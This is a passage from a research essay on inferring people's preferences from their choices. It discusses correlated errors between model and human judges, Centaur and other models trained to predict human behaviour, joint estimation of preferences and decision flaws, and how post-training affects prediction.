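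Reflection may not lead to a single answer either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of survey questions can change what people say about their own values. A system trained to match human judgement would therefore have to match the judgements of particular people, asked in a particular way.

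Some errors don't depend on this dispute. The gym members predicted more than twice as many visits as they made, and that forecast was wrong under any theory of what goals are. Someone who walks to a closed noodle shop believing it is open is also wrong under any theory, and an observer who overlooks the false belief has made a factual mistake about the walker.

Evans and colleagues end by calling for standards other than human inferences for judging such systems, which implies that those inferences can be wrong. Someone who thinks that human judgement defines true goals could accept this if the new standards were better-informed human judgements. In Omar's case, both sides would want to know what he orders in advance, how he feels about his afternoons, and what he thinks when he sees the two sets of choices together. They would disagree only about whether Omar and everyone who knew him could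 consider all of this carefully and still be mistaken about what he wants.

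## Detecting and correcting an error that people and models share

Omar's colleagues would be poor judges of a language model's inference that he loves biscuits, because most of them would have inferred the same. Liu and colleagues point out that many comparisons between language models and people rely on human impressions of similarity. If raters expect others to be more rational than they are, a model that makes the same mistake will seem right to them, and a simulated person who acts too rationally will seem human. People expect some biases in others but usually underestimate them, so raters could approve of a model that fails to match human behaviour. Training the model on that approval could reinforce the error.

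### Why agreement between similar judges is weak evidence

Suppose a language model judges which of two snacks a person prefers, and a human rater checks the answer. Each is wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree, they are wrong one time in 17.

Now suppose that in one case in nine, a temptation that neither judge knows about misleads them both. In the remaining cases, each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each judge is still wrong in 20% of all cases, but they are now both wrong in 12%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

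| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Two judges agree | 68% | 84% |
| Two judges are wrong when they agree | 6% | 14% |
| The majority of 11 judges is wrong | 1% | 11% |

The judges with a shared blind spot agree more often, which makes them look more reliable, but their shared answer is more than twice as likely to be wrong. Adding judges barely helps, because voting removes only the errors that judges make independently. A check that fails for different reasons would help more.

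### Checks that do not depend on raters' opinions

Researchers can compare a model's predictions with what people did. Liu and colleagues did this and found that GPT-4o expected people to gamble more rationally than they did. The same method would work for gym visits. But a model can predict Omar's snacks correctly and still be wrong about what he wants.

A poor model can also look good when it is tested on predicting one choice at a time. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the odds swap without warning, and people usually change their choice several rounds later. If a player switches once in 100 rounds, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice gets 98 of the last 99 rounds right. But the same rule would never switch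 if it played the game itself.

Experimenters can instead decide what each choice is worth, for example by paying participants $3 for a red token and $1 for a blue one. They then know which token a participant should want, while an observer has to infer this from the choices alone. Milli and Dragan assigned goals of this kind to participants who walked across grids of safe and dangerous tiles. But participants may also care about finishing early, being fair or trying something new. Tokens are also less tempting than cake, so this check is better at revealing poor planning than lapses of self-control.

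The remaining check is to ask people later what they think of their choices. If Omar regrets the biscuits on most afternoons and never regrets the fruit, that is evidence against a strong preference for biscuits. But regret also depends on luck. Someone who turns down $10 for an 80% chance of $100 will get nothing one time in five, and may then regret a good decision. People may also say they regret the biscuits because they think they should. And people reflecting on their own choices can miss the same bias that raters miss, since Fedyk's participants expected no present bias in themselves. Giving the later opinion priority is also a normative assumption.

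Each check has its own weakness, so it is more reassuring when they agree than when several raters do.

### Training on human choices

The most direct correction is to train a model on what people chose, so that it has to predict their mistakes as well as their sensible decisions. *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) did this with data from psychology experiments. The resulting models predicted behaviour better than traditional cognitive models in two areas of decision-making, and training on several tasks helped them predict behaviour in a new task. One of the datasets was choices13k, the source of the gambles in which GPT-4o later mispredicted people's choices.

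Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the approach to 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. To build their model, Centaur, they wrote each experiment out as text and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15% of the model's size. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of what people did, not on its predictions of the instructions.

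The table converts their published scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to a person's actual response:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar kind of task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
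| Logical reasoning, which the training left out | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur also seems to have learned something specific to people. In economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial agent whose responses had similar overall statistics.

The two teams disagree about how Centaur behaves when it makes a series of choices by itself. Both tested this with the horizon task, in which people explore an uncertain option more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not change with the number left in the way people's do. The results may differ because the teams measured different things, and a system can match people's average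 score without matching the pattern of their choices. The pattern matters more for researchers who want to use Centaur in place of participants, because the task is meant to measure it.

In the game where the odds swap, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did but adapted less well when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. This result is weaker evidence about human behaviour because the comparison data came from a simulated learner. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting task it was not trained on.

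Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar outputs do not establish a similar process. These objections matter little for predicting the next choice but more for inferring goals, because Centaur's training rewarded only correct predictions and never required it to separate what Omar likes from what tempts him.

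A model may predict human choices well without being trained on them. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, 2024) reports that a small model trained only on arithmetic predicted such choices better than many traditional cognitive models. A model's success at predicting which gambles people choose is therefore weak evidence that it has learned about people.

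Training can also change how a model reasons before it predicts. GPT-4o's predictions about gambles became too rational when it wrote out its reasoning, but this may not happen with every model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a project that trained a model on people's risky choices with reinforcement learning and found that the written reasoning contributed to accurate predictions.

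### Telling the model what to allow for

Describing a human bias in the model's prompt, for example that people eat more of whatever is within reach, would take much less work. In principle this should help, because Chan and colleagues' observer often did much better when it was given the type of bias, even without its exact strength. But the model also has to use the information and adjust its inferences by roughly the right amount.

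The closest large test gave models facts about each person, which barely helped. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected Psych-201, a dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Before each participant's record, they added a short interview that gave details such as age, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. The benefit of adding the interview ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's d, which is a difference divided by the standard deviation; a value of 0.2 usually counts as small. The benefit was negligible even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

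This result covers stable facts about people, not their circumstances when they choose. Even if knowing Omar's age and education doesn't help predict his snack, knowing that the biscuits are on his desk could help a lot.

Bini and colleagues also found that adding useful information to their rational-investor instruction did not reduce the models' biases. But these biases were in the models' own choices, not in predictions about other people.

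Omar's snack choices could be used for a more direct test. One group of prompts would give only his choices, another would add where the snacks were, and a third would also explain that food within reach tempts people. Researchers would then score the model's predictions of what he chooses on afternoons when both snacks are in the kitchen. Including people who don't have this weakness would show whether the model had started to attribute everyone's choices to temptation.

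### Letting a language model propose and a statistical model estimate

Language models are good at suggesting reasons why someone might have made a choice, but less reliable at judging how much evidence supports each one. Some researchers therefore use a language model to suggest the reasons and a statistical model to weigh them against the person's choices.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) apply this to choices between options that differ in many ways at once. Someone who picks Brown University over Penn State probably does so because they like small classes, not because Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. Nothing in a standard statistical model favors the first explanation.

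Their method starts by asking a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, such as pairs of films. The language model condenses these reasons into ten dimensions, including emotional depth, action and humour, and compares films on each. The researchers then find the direction that matches each dimension in a numerical representation of the films. Finally, a statistical model estimates how much a particular person cares about each dimension. It uses the noisy-rational rule for two options:

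P(film 1 over film 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_k θ_k × (x_1k − x_2k)))

Here x_1k and x_2k are the two films' positions on dimension k, and θ_k is the weight the person gives it.

After 20 choices per person, this method predicted people's other choices more accurately than ten random directions did, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for moral dilemmas. In other versions of the experiment, participants could correct what the model had inferred about them. When they could confirm or remove each inference, accuracy rose by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve for films. Participants still clearly preferred the summaries of their film tastes that used their corrections.

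People can therefore approve of a description of themselves that doesn't improve predictions, though the description may still be right. If Omar removed "loves biscuits" from his own summary, the model would predict his snacks at the desk less accurately, even if he really prefers fruit. Predictive accuracy can't be used to tell a flattering edit from a correction like Omar's.

The method also has no separate term for bias, so anything that consistently affects a choice becomes part of the person's estimated preferences. Omar's temptation would count as a taste for biscuits unless he corrected it.

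Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do estimate the two together. Their choosers are language models playing games of up to five rounds, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common good or take from a shared resource. Four preference parameters describe how much a player cares about money, the partner's share of it, inequality and the environment. Five others describe how the player falls short of perfect choice. The probability of action a is

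P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε / n

Here p_full is a noisy-rational choice based on all the remaining rounds, and p_one is based on only the current round. The player looks one round ahead with probability ω and picks at random among the n actions with probability ε. The other three parameters control noise, the discounting of later rewards, and a tendency to repeat the last action.

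Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of preferences and imperfections. A player might contribute little because it cares little about others or because it failed to look ahead. Varying the game helps to separate these explanations. The last round requires no planning, so a player that is only short-sighted should choose as well as anyone, while a selfish one will still contribute little.

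The approach still starts from the assumption of rationality. Abels and colleagues chose priors that favour players who look ahead and choose well, then revised those priors using the data. This is more cautious than fixing the assumption in advance, but with little data the prior will largely determine the answer.

Researchers told three language models what to value, using 23 different combinations of priorities, then estimated the models' preferences from their choices in games. The estimates correlated with the instructions at between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. Estimating preferences and imperfections together also predicted new choices better than estimating either alone. But when the models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it should have been 1, and it averaged 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. Assigning preferences does not show whether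 the models followed the instructions less closely in the second game or the method estimated their preferences wrongly.

The mathematics and the idea of varying the situation to separate preferences from mistakes would work equally well for people, but the estimates may be less accurate. Each language model played hundreds of versions of a game and repeated many of them ten times with no memory of earlier attempts, which no person could do. People also have other biases, and a model of Omar would need a term for temptation. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

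Language models could also help propose the biases. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes complete models of human choice as computer code. These models matched or exceeded both Centaur and researchers' best handwritten models. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) notes that people can inspect such code.

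A shared blind spot could still survive this division of work. The statistical model can use the data to reject a bad explanation, but it chooses only among those the language model proposes, which may be limited to the ones that would occur to most people.

### What correction might cost

A model that learns to expect human mistakes may become worse at understanding what people mean. In the word game with the blue square and the blue circle, a listener who expected careless speakers learned much less from hearing "blue" than one who expected careful speakers. If a model inferred a low b from people's erratic choices between gambles and applied it to their words, it would miss much of what careful speakers imply. It could avoid this by learning that people who are careless with gambles may still choose their words carefully.

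Turning a model into an assistant seems to make it worse at predicting human behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had received further training. Training to follow instructions worsened predictions of human responses by an average d of 0.11, and training to reason by 0.14. These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-following grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family of models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The later models also picked people's most common response less often than the base models did, so underestimating random noise does not fully explain their worse predictions.

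Further training can also make a model more accurate about people, depending on what the training rewards. Centaur, a version of Llama trained to predict human choices, did about as well as the original on standard tests of ability, and better on some, so this training did not make it less capable in general. In the 2026 study, it also predicted behaviour in tasks outside its training better than the original did (d = 0.28).

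Neither result shows whether getting better at predicting people makes a model worse at interpreting them, because standard tests of ability don't measure how well a model understands an incomplete request. Researchers could give Centaur and the original Llama the block-building instructions from "Pragmatic Pia" and "Literal Lisa". If Centaur filled in Pia's missing details less often than Llama, its training would have made it worse at interpretation. If it filled them in as often and was also more cautious with Lisa, a single model might both predict and interpret people well, without the separate models that Liu and colleagues propose.
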